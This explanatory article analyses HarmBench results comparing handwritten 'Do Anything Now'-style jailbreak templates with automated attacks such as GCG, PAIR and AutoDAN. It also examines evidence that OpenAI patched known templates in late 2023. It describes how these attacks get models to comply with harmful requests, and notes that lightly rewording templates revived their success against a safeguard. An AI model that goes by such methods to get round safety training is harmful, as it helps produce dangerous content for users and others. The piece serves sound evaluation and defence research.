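# Human-written jailbreak templates and automated attacks in HarmBench

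## What are human jailbreak templates, and how did HarmBench test them?

Safety training teaches a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. People have written jailbreaks by hand and traded them online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers have since built automated attacks, programs that generate jailbreaks without a person writing each one.

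HarmBench is a benchmark for comparing jailbreak attacks under the same conditions. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used it to test 18 methods on 33 models and defences. One method was a fixed set of handwritten templates in the style of "Do Anything Now" (DAN), which did far worse than the leading automated attacks on most of the safety-trained models. Developers may have patched the famous jailbreaks by changing their models so that the known texts stopped working. Whether the result supports that explanation depends a good deal on which templates the researchers used and how they counted a success.

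### Safety training and the DAN family

A common form of safety training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. The model learns a tendency to refuse dangerous requests rather than a rule that checks each request against a list, so the wording around a request can change whether the model refuses. In the typical case shown in *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a model refuses a dangerous question asked plainly but answers it in detail when the user adds jailbreak text.

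Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts with its activity on harmless ones. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal space that tracks refusal. When they removed that direction, the models they tested complied far more often. Six jailbreak methods, including handwritten templates, all reduced activity along it, by up to 83%. So a template from a forum and a jailbreak generated by an optimisation program may work on a model in much the same way.

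DAN is a family of handwritten jailbreaks in which the user tells the model to answer as a character who has no rules. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) classifies DAN as role-playing, along with a prompt that sets up an amoral AI persona. It also lists other types of handwritten jailbreaks, such as prompts that forbid the model to refuse and prompts that hide the request in a poem.

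A human template, as the term is used here, is a handwritten jailbreak with a slot for any request. Once someone has written it, anyone can copy it and insert their own request. This makes templates easy to test in bulk. For example, applying six jailbreaks to a list of 520 harmful requests gives 3,120 test inputs. Templates are also easy to defend against, at least in principle, because their text is public and barely changes between uses.

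### Where the templates came from

HarmBench drew on a collection by Shen and colleagues, who gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. FlowGPT, a website for sharing prompts, supplied 405 of the jailbreaks, and the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak supplied 225.

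The researchers mostly relied on users' own labels. They collected posts tagged "Jailbreak", and two of them reviewed the prompts extracted from Reddit. As a check, three people then labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and their labels agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). The labels mark prompts that were attempts at a jailbreak, whether or not they worked.

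Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Another 28 shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, with about nine prompts each. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt in the collection. Many combined several tactics, such as a fictional setting and a claim that the user had special privileges.

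Mazeika and colleagues describe the templates they took from this work in one line, as a fixed set found in the wild and similar to DAN. The description includes no criterion for choosing them. The choice matters because the prompts varied enormously in quality, so a set picked for effectiveness would be quite a different test from one picked at random. In Shen and colleagues' own tests, which also followed the prompts across successive versions of ChatGPT, the best five reached a 95% success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

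### The harmful behaviours

HarmBench starts from 510 harmful behaviours, each a short description of something a model should not do. To write them, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, then composed the behaviours by hand. They filtered out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, such as a request to write an encryption function, which could come from a security engineer as easily as from an extortionist.

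HarmBench did not use the templates on the 110 of its 510 behaviours that involve an image. The other 400 are text only. Of these, 200 are "standard" behaviours, which are self-contained requests like those in earlier benchmarks. Another 100 are "contextual" behaviours, which are more specific because each request refers to a passage of background material supplied with it. One of the researchers searched Google for ten minutes on each of 20 contextual behaviours and found none of the answers, compared with about half for samples from two older datasets. The last 100 behaviours ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text.

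### How each attack produces its inputs

For every behaviour, an attack method generates one or more test inputs. With a human template, the researchers simply insert the description of the behaviour into the slot. Each template stays the same across target models.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) adds a string of tokens to the request and keeps revising it to make the target model more likely to begin its reply by complying. It needs the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to find useful revisions, so the researchers could run it only on open models. It is also slow, taking about 20 minutes for one test input on a small model. GCG-Multi looks for a single string that works across many requests. GCG-Transfer does the same but optimises the string against four open models at once, and the researchers could then use it on any model, including closed ones such as GPT-4. Four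 older methods in the comparison (AutoPrompt, PEZ, GBDA and UAT) also search for a string of tokens but use different techniques.

Other attacks use a second language model as the attacker. In PAIR, the attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's response, then revises the prompt and tries again. TAP does the same along several branches, and TAP-Transfer reuses prompts that TAP developed against GPT-4. In PAP, the attacker model rewords the request using a persuasion technique, and HarmBench used the five techniques that had done best in earlier work. Zero-Shot, the simplest of these attacks, has the attacker write prompts without any feedback. Stochastic Few-Shot improves on it by giving the attacker examples of its more promising earlier attempts.

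AutoDAN is partly handwritten and partly automated. It starts with handwritten jailbreak prompts, similar to the human templates, and uses a genetic algorithm to vary and recombine them, keeping the versions most likely to draw a harmful response from the target model. Unlike the templates, the resulting prompts are adapted to the model under attack, which requires access to the model's internal probabilities.

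Some of the automated attacks originally used a commercial model as attacker or evaluator. To save resources, Mazeika and colleagues generally replaced it with the open model Mixtral 8x7B, and they acknowledge that this can make an attack less effective. The templates needed no such substitution, so if anything it favoured them in the comparison.

The control is the direct request, in which the researchers send only the description of the behaviour. Some models comply with a large share of these requests, so a high score under a template is little evidence of the template's effect on those models. If a model complies less often with the template than without it, the template hinders the attacker.

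Some later scores under the HarmBench name come only from this control, so they don't measure how models respond to jailbreaks, handwritten or otherwise. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *helm harmbench*, a dataset of responses from 81 models, Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends each of the 400 text behaviours directly and grades the responses with a different judge.

### Responses and the judge

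Each test input then goes to the target model, which generates up to 512 tokens. The model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so the same input should yield the same response every time, and retrying it shouldn't help an attacker. The fixed length matters because earlier papers used different lengths, and Mazeika and colleagues found that this choice could shift success rates by up to 30% under earlier scoring methods.

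A judge decides whether the response exhibits the behaviour. For everything except copyright, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, which the researchers fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. To measure a model's willingness separately from its skill, the judge counts any clear attempt as a success for the attacker, even a botched one. If the behaviour is to write a program that records keystrokes, for example, code with errors in it still counts. A vague or very short answer does not count, and neither does a discussion of the topic. A model that adopts the DAN persona and claims to be free of restrictions, but provides nothing harmful, therefore counts as having resisted the attack. For copyright, the judge checks for the actual protected text by comparing digital fingerprints of the response and the original.

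The judge agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a validation set of about 600 responses. Searching for stock refusal phrases, a common method in earlier work, matched the human labels on 69.9% of the same set. However, the validation set paired responses the judge had marked as successes with ones it had marked as failures, whereas successes are rare on a well-defended model.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran GCG against two Llama models and had one person label all 1,040 responses. The HarmBench judge agreed with the person on 97% of the responses, but it missed 21 of the 48 successes the person found and counted 6 others that the person did not. Fourteen of the misses were one model's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news, and people can reasonably disagree about what is harmful there. Wan and colleagues also do not treat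 one person's labels as the truth. Still, errors on this scale make a HarmBench score of 1% or 2% uncertain. They would not produce a gap of tens of percentage points between two attacks unless the judge missed far more successes under one attack than under the other.

### The attack success rate, and how many templates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of test inputs that the judge counts as successes. For one behaviour, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

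$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *y* is the behaviour, *g* the attack method and *f* the target model. The attack produces *N* test inputs, *x*₁ to *x*<sub>N</sub>. The model's response to input *x*ᵢ, cut off at *T* = 512 tokens, is *f*<sub>T</sub>(*x*ᵢ), and the judge *c* scores it 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An attack's score on a model is the average over all behaviours.

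For the human templates, *N* is the number of templates tried per request. HarmBench's description of the method omits this number, but the scores on the 100 copyright behaviours indicate it. With *N* inputs for each of 100 behaviours, one additional success raises the score by 1/*N* of a percentage point. PAIR's copyright scores are whole numbers for every model, which is consistent with one input per behaviour. The human-template scores are multiples of 0.2 for 28 of the 29 models, which suggests five templates per request. PAP, which uses five persuasion techniques, also has scores in steps of 0.2. The one exception among the human-template scores is 5.7, for Google's Gemini Pro. That model's TAP score is also fractional (22.3, where every other model has a whole number), so a few missing responses are a more likely explanation than a different number of templates.

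The figure of five is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. The steps cannot show whether the researchers put every request into the same five templates or drew five from a longer list each time.

The formula averages over the five templates, which is a demanding way to score a collection. If one template worked on every request and the other four never worked, the ASR would be 20%, although a user who tried all five would succeed every time. PAIR, by contrast, submits one prompt per behaviour after a series of revisions against the target, and the discarded drafts do not lower its ASR.

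## How far behind automated attacks did the human templates fall?

On Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta had hardened through several rounds of manual attack testing, the human templates succeeded 0.8% of the time, PAIR 9.3% and GCG 32.5%. Across all 29 text models in Mazeika and colleagues' comparison, the templates averaged 27.3% and PAIR 40.7%, a larger gap in percentage points than on Llama 2 7B but a much smaller one in proportion. On a few models with little safety training, the templates succeeded more often than PAIR.

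The table gives attack success rates in percent over all 400 text behaviours, taken from the 27 February 2024 version of the HarmBench paper. The rows for Gemini Pro and Claude 2, whose weights are private, show GCG-Transfer instead of GCG.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Human templates | Direct request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.5 | 14.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
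| Vicuna 7B | 65.5 | 53.5 | 39.0 | 24.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.8 | 52.5 | 58.0 | 46.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 56.8 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 18.0 (transfer) | 35.1 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Claude 2 | 2.7 (transfer) | 4.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

PAIR beat the templates on 25 of the 29 models. GCG beat them on 17 of the 19 models where the researchers ran it. The two exceptions were SOLAR and R2D2, a model that the researchers had trained specifically to resist GCG.

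Averaged over all 29 models, the human templates scored about two points higher than direct requests, a small gain for some 500 tokens of role-play. They added about 15 points on Vicuna 7B and nothing on Llama 2 7B. On 13 models they scored lower than the direct request, though only slightly lower on SOLAR.

### Where the gap narrows or disappears

The templates beat PAIR on four models: Mistral 7B, SOLAR, Starling 7B and Zephyr 7B. The developers of Mistral and SOLAR took no specific safety measures in training, and Zephyr's developers did not train it to avoid harmful outputs. Starling's training did include a reward for harmlessness. SOLAR already complied with 61.3% of direct requests, so it had few refusals for a jailbreak to overcome, and PAIR's rewritten prompts did slightly worse than the originals. The templates clearly helped only on Mistral, by about 12 points. A tie with PAIR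 on models like these is weak evidence that the templates are good jailbreaks.

The Claude 2 results are uninformative for the opposite reason, because every attack scored under 5%, leaving little room for differences between attacks. Anthropic's interface also included filters that the researchers could not switch off, so an attack may have failed because of a filter rather than because the model refused. Google's interface for Gemini Pro had filters too.

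The published averages aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of models. GCG averaged 54.3% over only the 19 open models on which HarmBench ran it, while the templates' 27.3% includes the Claude models and other hard targets. On the same 19 models, the templates averaged 34.0% and PAIR 45.7%. That puts the templates about 20 points behind GCG, compared with 27 in the published averages.

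The best automated attacks beat the human templates, but several others did no better than them. PAP had an average success rate of 16.6% and Zero-Shot 25.4%. PEZ, GBDA and UAT averaged between 29.0% and 30.8%, slightly above the templates' overall average but below the 34.0% the templates averaged on the same 19 models.

Trial and error accounts for much of the difference. PAP and Zero-Shot write a new prompt for each request without testing it, while the attacks that clearly beat the templates all test candidate prompts against a model and keep the promising ones. That model need not be the target. TAP-Transfer averaged 48.3% by reusing prompts that TAP developed against GPT-4. Like the templates, these prompts are not adjusted for each new target, but each was developed for one particular request.

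AutoDAN is a closer comparison because it starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them against the target model. It averaged 52.7% on 21 open models, compared with 35.1% for the unmodified templates, but it reached only 0.5% on Llama 2 7B. That model seems to have resisted this style of jailbreak and not only the templates' exact wording, though AutoDAN's search may just have worked badly on it.

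### Differences between kinds of request

The overall scores combine three quite different sets of behaviours. The templates did help on the 200 standard behaviours, where they succeeded 31.9% of the time on average, compared with 23.9% for direct requests. Qwen 72B, an open model from Alibaba, complied with 8.5% of the standard requests when asked directly and 42.2% with a template.

On the 100 contextual behaviours, which come with background material, the templates succeeded 41.4% of the time on average and direct requests 46.2%. Models were already much more likely to comply with these requests, and adding a DAN-style persona lowered the average success rate.

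The 100 copyright behaviours lower every score because an attack succeeds only if the model reproduces the protected text. Averaging the models' individual copyright scores gives 4.3% for the templates, 7.3% for direct requests and 7.5% for PAIR. (The printed averages do not match the columns above them.) Many of the smaller models probably could not recite the text at all, so a quarter of the benchmark is a poor test of whether a jailbreak overcame a refusal. Excluding copyright and contextual behaviours widens the gap between GCG and the templates on Vicuna 7B from 26.5 points to 42.5.

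### How averaging penalises the templates

HarmBench's averaging can hide much of what five templates offer an attacker who tries them all. Suppose that each template succeeds on 10% of requests, independently of the others. The ASR is then 10%, but the chance that at least one of the five works is

$$1-(1-0.1)^5 \approx 0.41$$

or 41%. Independence is a generous assumption, since templates share tactics and probably succeed on the same easy requests. If half the requests defeated every template, and each template had a 20% chance on the other half, the average would still be 10%. At least one template would then work on about 34% of requests. If all five always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be just 10%.

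Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that researchers often compare success rates that measure different things. In one published comparison, an attack scored 89% when judged on the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG scored 31% with only one response per request. A method that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

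They also tried the simplest possible attack on Llama 2 7B, sending 160 plain requests 50 times each with the randomness of the model's responses turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests sent once. Many of the requests were innocuous, including one for tips on using adult dating apps, so neither number is a good measure of Llama 2's safety. But the difference shows how much the number of attempts and the settings can matter.

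Repeating a prompt gains nothing in HarmBench because the same input should always produce the same response, but PAIR and GCG can still search for an effective prompt before scoring starts. In the GCG run that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, the program revised its string 500 times for each request, and only the final version was scored.

HarmBench's published scores do not show how often at least one template worked on a request, but they can be used to calculate an upper limit. If HarmBench used five templates per request, as the copyright scores suggest, the templates' 0.8% success rate on Llama 2 7B represents about 15 successes in 2,000 attempts. Even if every success came on a different request, an attacker trying all five templates would have succeeded on only about 15 of the 400 requests, compared with 37 for PAIR and 130 for GCG. On Llama 2 70B, the limit is 45 requests, and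 PAIR succeeded on 58. Averaging the scores across templates therefore cannot explain why the templates did worse on these models.

The published averages are not enough to tell whether PAIR would beat someone who tried all five templates on Vicuna 7B or Gemini Pro. Depending on how much the templates' successes overlapped, at least one template could have worked on 39% to about 76% of requests to Vicuna 7B, and PAIR's 53.5% falls inside that range. For Gemini Pro, the range is 12% to about 60%, which also includes PAIR's score.

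The penalty also applied to some of the automated attacks. The copyright scores for PAP, Zero-Shot, PEZ and GBDA move in the same steps of 0.2, so the researchers apparently averaged five inputs per request for them too. The templates did well against these four attacks, and the comparison was reasonably fair, at least in how the scores were computed.

### A test with about equal attempts

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) compared templates with PAIR. The main test used 390 questions from Shen and colleagues, 30 in each of 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. Takemoto put each question into 24 templates, three from each of eight online communities, and counted the attack as successful if any of the 24 worked, a rule closer to what an attacker cares about. PAIR could revise its prompt up to 25 times. As a control, Takemoto asked each question directly 25 times at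 the models' default settings, so the responses could vary.

A second test used 50 plainly harmful requests from the original PAIR research. The table gives success rates in percent for both tests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 here are the November 2023 snapshots.

| Target model | Templates, main test | PAIR, main test | Repeated direct requests, main test | Templates, 50 harmful requests | PAIR, 50 harmful requests |
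| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.3 | 72.8 | 34.4 | 8 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 35.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 | 2 | 88 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.6 | 84.1 | 55.9 | 58 | 72 |

With roughly equal numbers of attempts, the templates still succeeded less often than PAIR on all three models. On GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, they also succeeded less often than repeated direct requests. Takemoto suggests that many of the templates were written with GPT-3.5 in mind, and on that model they did succeed more often than the repeated requests. The GPT-4 figures probably come from fewer questions than the others, since every category score is a multiple of 10, which suggests ten questions per category. If so, the templates succeeded on 46 of 130 questions and the repeated direct requests on 61.

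The main test also overstates how well the templates work, because some of its questions are hardly harmful, such as which stocks to buy or how to manage a suspected bowel disease. On GPT-3.5, the templates scored 96.7% on financial advice and 93.3% on health, ahead of PAIR on both. But they scored 6.7% on fraud to PAIR's 60.0%, and 10.0% on physical harm to PAIR's 66.7%. The pattern was similar on the 50 harmful requests, where the templates failed almost completely against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

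Gemini Pro was an exception to this pattern. The templates did better on the 50 harmful requests than on the milder set, and came within 14 points of PAIR. In the main test, GPT-3.5 judged whether a response directly answered the question, while in the second it rated the jailbreak's success on a scale. This difference may have contributed to the result, but Takemoto does not explain it.

Counting any success among 24 attempts also gives a judge 24 chances to make a mistake in the attacker's favour. Such mistakes do not seem to have been a serious problem for ordinary refusals. On GPT-3.5, Takemoto's direct requests about fraud and illegal activity produced 1,500 responses, and the judge counted none as a success. It could still have made more mistakes on the stranger responses that role-play templates tend to produce.

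Takemoto's results suggest that the gap is not just a product of HarmBench's averaging. They do not show how large the gap would be if HarmBench counted the best of five templates, because Takemoto used different questions, different templates and a different judge. Takemoto also ran PAIR with the target model itself as the attacker, while HarmBench used Mixtral. Takemoto did not pick the templates for their effectiveness, and the success of Shen and colleagues' best five suggests that an attacker who knew which templates currently worked could do better with fewer attempts.

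Both comparisons also test only fixed text, which is a small part of what people can do. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), people attacked defended models over several turns of conversation and could adapt to each response. Their success rate exceeded 70% on HarmBench behaviours, against defences with reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks.

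## Do the low scores show that known jailbreaks had been patched?

The low scores very probably do show that known jailbreaks had been patched in GPT-3.5 Turbo. For most of the other models, the templates' low scores are just as easy to explain without a patch. Mazeika and colleagues do not discuss patching. They conclude that no attack works on every model, that no model resists every attack, and that larger models in a family are no more robust than smaller ones.

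### How a patch would show in the scores

If a developer blocks only known templates, the model can still comply with about as many direct requests as before, and attacks that look nothing like a template can keep most of their success rate. Making the model refuse harmful requests more often in general should also make direct requests fail more often.

Templates can also fail because they are badly written. Shen and colleagues describe a plain request for campaign emails that ChatGPT answered in detail. When they put the same request into a template, ChatGPT declined, saying that the character it was playing had a different purpose. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that some complicated templates distracted the model, which discussed the template's contents instead of answering the question. HarmBench's judge counts these responses as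 failures, the same as ordinary refusals.

A confusing template can therefore do worse than a direct request even if nobody has patched it. Orca 2 13B is a likely example, since its developers did not explicitly consider safety when they fine-tuned it. On HarmBench's contextual requests, it complied with 83.0% when asked directly but only 59.2% when the request was inside a template. A sudden change between two versions of the same model would be better evidence of a patch, because a template that confuses one version will probably confuse the next.

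### OpenAI's June and November 2023 snapshots

HarmBench includes two snapshots (dated, fixed versions) of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4. Mazeika and colleagues left out the March 2023 versions because OpenAI had not guaranteed to keep them available. As far as the researchers knew, OpenAI's interface applied no filters, so the scores should reflect the models alone. The table gives success rates in percent over all 400 text behaviours.

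| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November | GPT-4, June | GPT-4 Turbo, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human templates | 24.5 | 2.8 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Direct request | 21.3 | 33.0 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| GCG-Transfer | 38.9 | 42.5 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| PAIR | 46.8 | 35.0 | 39.3 | 33.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 62.3 | 47.5 | 54.8 | 58.5 |

On GPT-3.5, the templates' success rate fell by almost nine-tenths, while the model complied with more direct requests than before. The change is even clearer on the 200 standard behaviours. Compared with asking directly, using the templates raised the success rate from 16.5% to 25.9% in June but cut it from 35.0% to 2.7% in November. Assuming five templates per request, at least one of them worked on no more than 14% of all requests in November, so trying all five would have succeeded less often than asking directly.

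GCG-Transfer also did slightly better in November. Its strings of tokens don't resemble role-play, so a patch aimed at templates would probably not block them. However, PAIR, TAP-Transfer and PAP each lost about a quarter of their success, so the November version may also have become somewhat harder to persuade in ordinary language. A general change of that size would not explain why the templates' success rate fell so sharply, and it fits poorly with the rise in the success rate of direct requests.

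The case is weaker for GPT-4. The templates' score fell by 77%, but the score for direct requests also fell by 56%, so much of the drop could be because the newer model refuses more often. The templates were also already scoring lower than direct requests in June. OpenAI may have patched some of them by then, or they may never have worked well on GPT-4. And GPT-4 Turbo was a new model rather than a small update, so the two snapshots may differ in many other ways. Still, GCG-Transfer's score held steady and TAP-Transfer's rose, so GPT-4 Turbo was not more resistant to every attack. OpenAI may have both patched the templates and strengthened refusals, but these scores cannot separate the two effects.

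### A model that resisted templates without a patch

R2D2 is a useful counterexample because Mazeika and colleagues trained it and describe how. They started from the base version of Mistral 7B and used only one attack in training, GCG, with a pool of 180 inputs that they continually updated against the model as it learned. The training made the model less likely to begin a compliant answer to these inputs and more likely to give a fixed refusal.

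R2D2 nevertheless resisted the human templates, which succeeded 13.6% of the time. On Zephyr 7B, a comparable model built from the same base, they succeeded 66.0% of the time. PAIR succeeded 48.0% of the time on R2D2, not far below its 58.8% on Zephyr. Someone who saw only R2D2's scores for the templates and PAIR might well conclude that its developers had patched the model against the templates.

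Direct requests succeeded 14.2% of the time on R2D2 and 65.8% on Zephyr, almost the same as the templates on each model. This suggests that the templates scored low on R2D2 because it had learned to refuse harmful requests, not because known jailbreaks had been patched. Putting a request in a template made little difference, probably because the template leaves the harmful request in plain view, while PAIR rewrites it. On the November version of GPT-3.5, by contrast, the templates scored 30 points below direct requests.

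Takemoto found a similar imbalance with a defence that surrounds the user's message with reminders to answer responsibly and contains no information about particular templates. On GPT-3.5, it reduced the templates' success rate from 51.3% to 35.9%, but PAIR's only from 72.8% to 67.2%. A general defence can therefore lower the success rate of templates more than that of an attack that adapts to the model.

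This makes the Llama 2 scores hard to interpret, although at first they look like the best evidence of patching. On Llama 2 7B, the templates did no better than direct requests, and HarmBench includes no earlier version of the model for comparison. Meta may have trained the model on DAN-style prompts during its manual attack testing, but a model that refused almost every harmful request in any form would get the same scores.

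### What happened to ChatGPT during 2023

The strongest evidence for patching comes from outside HarmBench. Shen and colleagues tested three snapshots of GPT-3.5 with the same 390 questions. They used 55 templates from the 11 largest families in their collection, five from each, and 129 templates chosen at random from smaller groups. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
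| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No template | 41.0 | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| Large families, average | 68.5 | 67.1 | 10.3 |
| Large families, best template | 99.8 | 99.7 | 47.7 |
| Smaller groups, average | 64.4 | 61.4 | 16.2 |

The model answered about as many plain questions in November as in March, so it had not become stricter overall. Yet 39 of the 55 templates now succeeded less than 10% of the time. When Shen and colleagues put harmless questions into the templates that no longer worked, the November version refused those too, even "what is the result of 1 + 1". Nothing in that question would trigger a refusal, so the template must have. The templates are unlikely to have confused the model, since the June version handled them without trouble.

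Shen and colleagues inferred from this that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. They had reported their findings to OpenAI but had received no acknowledgement by the time they submitted the paper, so the inference is based entirely on the model's behaviour. The safeguard could have been a separate filter or additional training of the model, and either would count as patching.

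OpenAI probably did more than block a list of famous templates, because the less popular ones also lost most of their success. Three templates from the smaller groups, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Some Discord users had asked others not to share their prompts on public sites, to avoid detection. That may have helped a few templates keep working, but three are too few to tell.

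The safeguard was also sensitive to wording. Light changes to the text raised the best template's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The average over all the templates rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the kind of change, still well below June's 67.1%. It usually took fewer than ten rewordings to beat a template's original score. OpenAI had made the existing templates much less effective but had not fully blocked the methods they used.

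HarmBench reports a 24.5% success rate for the June snapshot, while Shen and colleagues report 67.1%. Shen and colleagues asked many mild questions that ChatGPT answered even without a template, while the copyright behaviours lower HarmBench's scores. The judges also applied different criteria, and Shen and colleagues took their 55 templates from the most widely shared families.

Scores still fell by almost the same proportion between June and November, 89% in HarmBench and 85% in Shen and colleagues' tests. The two sets of templates come from the same collection, but the tests used different questions and judges, so the fall is unlikely to be an artefact of either test.

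Takemoto counted any success among 24 templates and found a smaller decline on the same three snapshots, from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. A few templates that still work can keep this score high.

### Weaker evidence from earlier in the year

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked 100 sensitive questions with and without the AIM template and labelled the answers by hand. AIM has the model play an amoral chatbot, and it had more user votes than any other template on JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered.

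| Model and version | Plain question | With AIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, March | 2 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 8 | 96 |
| GPT-4, March | 21 | 78 |
| GPT-4, June | 5 | 31 |

Perhaps the best-known template of the time still worked almost perfectly on the June version of GPT-3.5. That agrees with Shen and colleagues, who found hardly any change before the November version. OpenAI therefore apparently made its changes to GPT-3.5 between June and November.

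AIM became much less effective on GPT-4, but the share of plain questions that the model answered fell proportionally more. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. GPT-4 had also become worse at following instructions. When they told it to answer the sensitive questions without apologising or mentioning that it was an AI, it followed the instruction 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. A template is largely a set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less reliably might not follow a template, even without a patch.

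Liu and colleagues used successive versions of DAN to ask 40 questions, five times each. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. They attribute DAN 5.0's low score to OpenAI having started to ban older versions. But they do not report an earlier test in which DAN 5.0 did better, and the later versions may have been better jailbreaks from the start. They list the same creation date, 25 February 2023, for DAN 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6. If that date is right, age cannot explain why only DAN 5.0 did badly among the three.

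Shen and colleagues suggest patching as a possible reason that the original DAN and its close variants disappear from their collection after 11 October 2023. But users may just have moved on to newer jailbreaks, and 11 October is almost four weeks before the date of the November snapshot.

### Defences built from observed jailbreaks

Later research shows that a developer can build a patch from very few examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested defences given one successful example of each of six kinds of attack. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, and the researchers used these to update a guard, a separate model that checks a message before the main model answers it.

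Retraining the guard reduced the attacks' success rate by 99.6% on average, and reduced the success of variants it had not seen by 93.6%. A simpler defence, which searched messages for patterns of text, cut the success of the original kinds of attack more than fifteenfold but worked much less well on the variants. The November version of GPT-3.5 was similarly vulnerable to rewording, but a poorly trained guard could be too, so we can't tell from this which method OpenAI used. The six attacks included PAIR, so developers can use this kind of patching against automated attacks as well as handwritten ones.

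Crude patching makes models refuse harmless questions, and newer systems try to avoid this. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor uses in its products. When staff confirm a new jailbreak technique, they supply at least 30 examples, and language models turn these into about 4,000 training samples. Half are harmless requests in the same style, which teach the guard not to block a message for its style alone. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. If a developer patched templates this way, asking for 1 + 1 inside a template would probably no longer expose the patch.

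The guard presented in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack, while Meta's Llama Guard needed four. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides 3,900 jailbreaks dated between February and December 2023 for testing whether a detector keeps up as the templates change.

Some defences now collect known jailbreaks automatically. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for published jailbreak datasets, prioritises the popular ones and adds their prompts to its store, for example weekly or monthly. Shen and colleagues' collection is public and widely used, so a system like this could easily pick up the templates that HarmBench drew from it. The templates would then score badly on any model behind that defence, regardless of how well the model resisted unpublished jailbreaks.

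## Do later tests and newer models agree?

Later tests mostly match HarmBench's results on well-defended models, where fixed templates rarely work but attacks that adapt to the model often do. Results on other models are less consistent. In some tests a popular template beat PAIR, and in one a DAN prompt did far better than GCG. People who write new jailbreaks as they go have done much better than old templates, and sometimes better than automated attacks.

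### Templates chosen for their success

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PAIR, may have given the templates a better chance than HarmBench did. It applied ten of the most successful templates from JailbreakChat to 100 harmful requests, with Llama Guard as the judge. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis, reprints the same test. The table shows success rates in percent.

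| Target model | PAIR | Ten templates, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 13B | 88 | 56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 51 | 20 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 48 | 3 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 17 |

The two columns measure different things. The template figure averages ten separate success rates, whereas PAIR needed only one success in up to 90 queries per request. Chao and colleagues call the comparison "not necessarily" fair for a different reason: picking the most successful templates favours the templates.

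Averaging across templates cannot explain the gap between the templates and PAIR on GPT-4. A 3% average over ten templates is about 30 successes in 1,000 attempts, so someone who tried all ten would have succeeded on at most about 30 of the 100 requests, while PAIR succeeded on 48. The same calculation cannot rule out averaging as the explanation for GPT-3.5 or Gemini Pro, where the templates had enough successes to cover every request.

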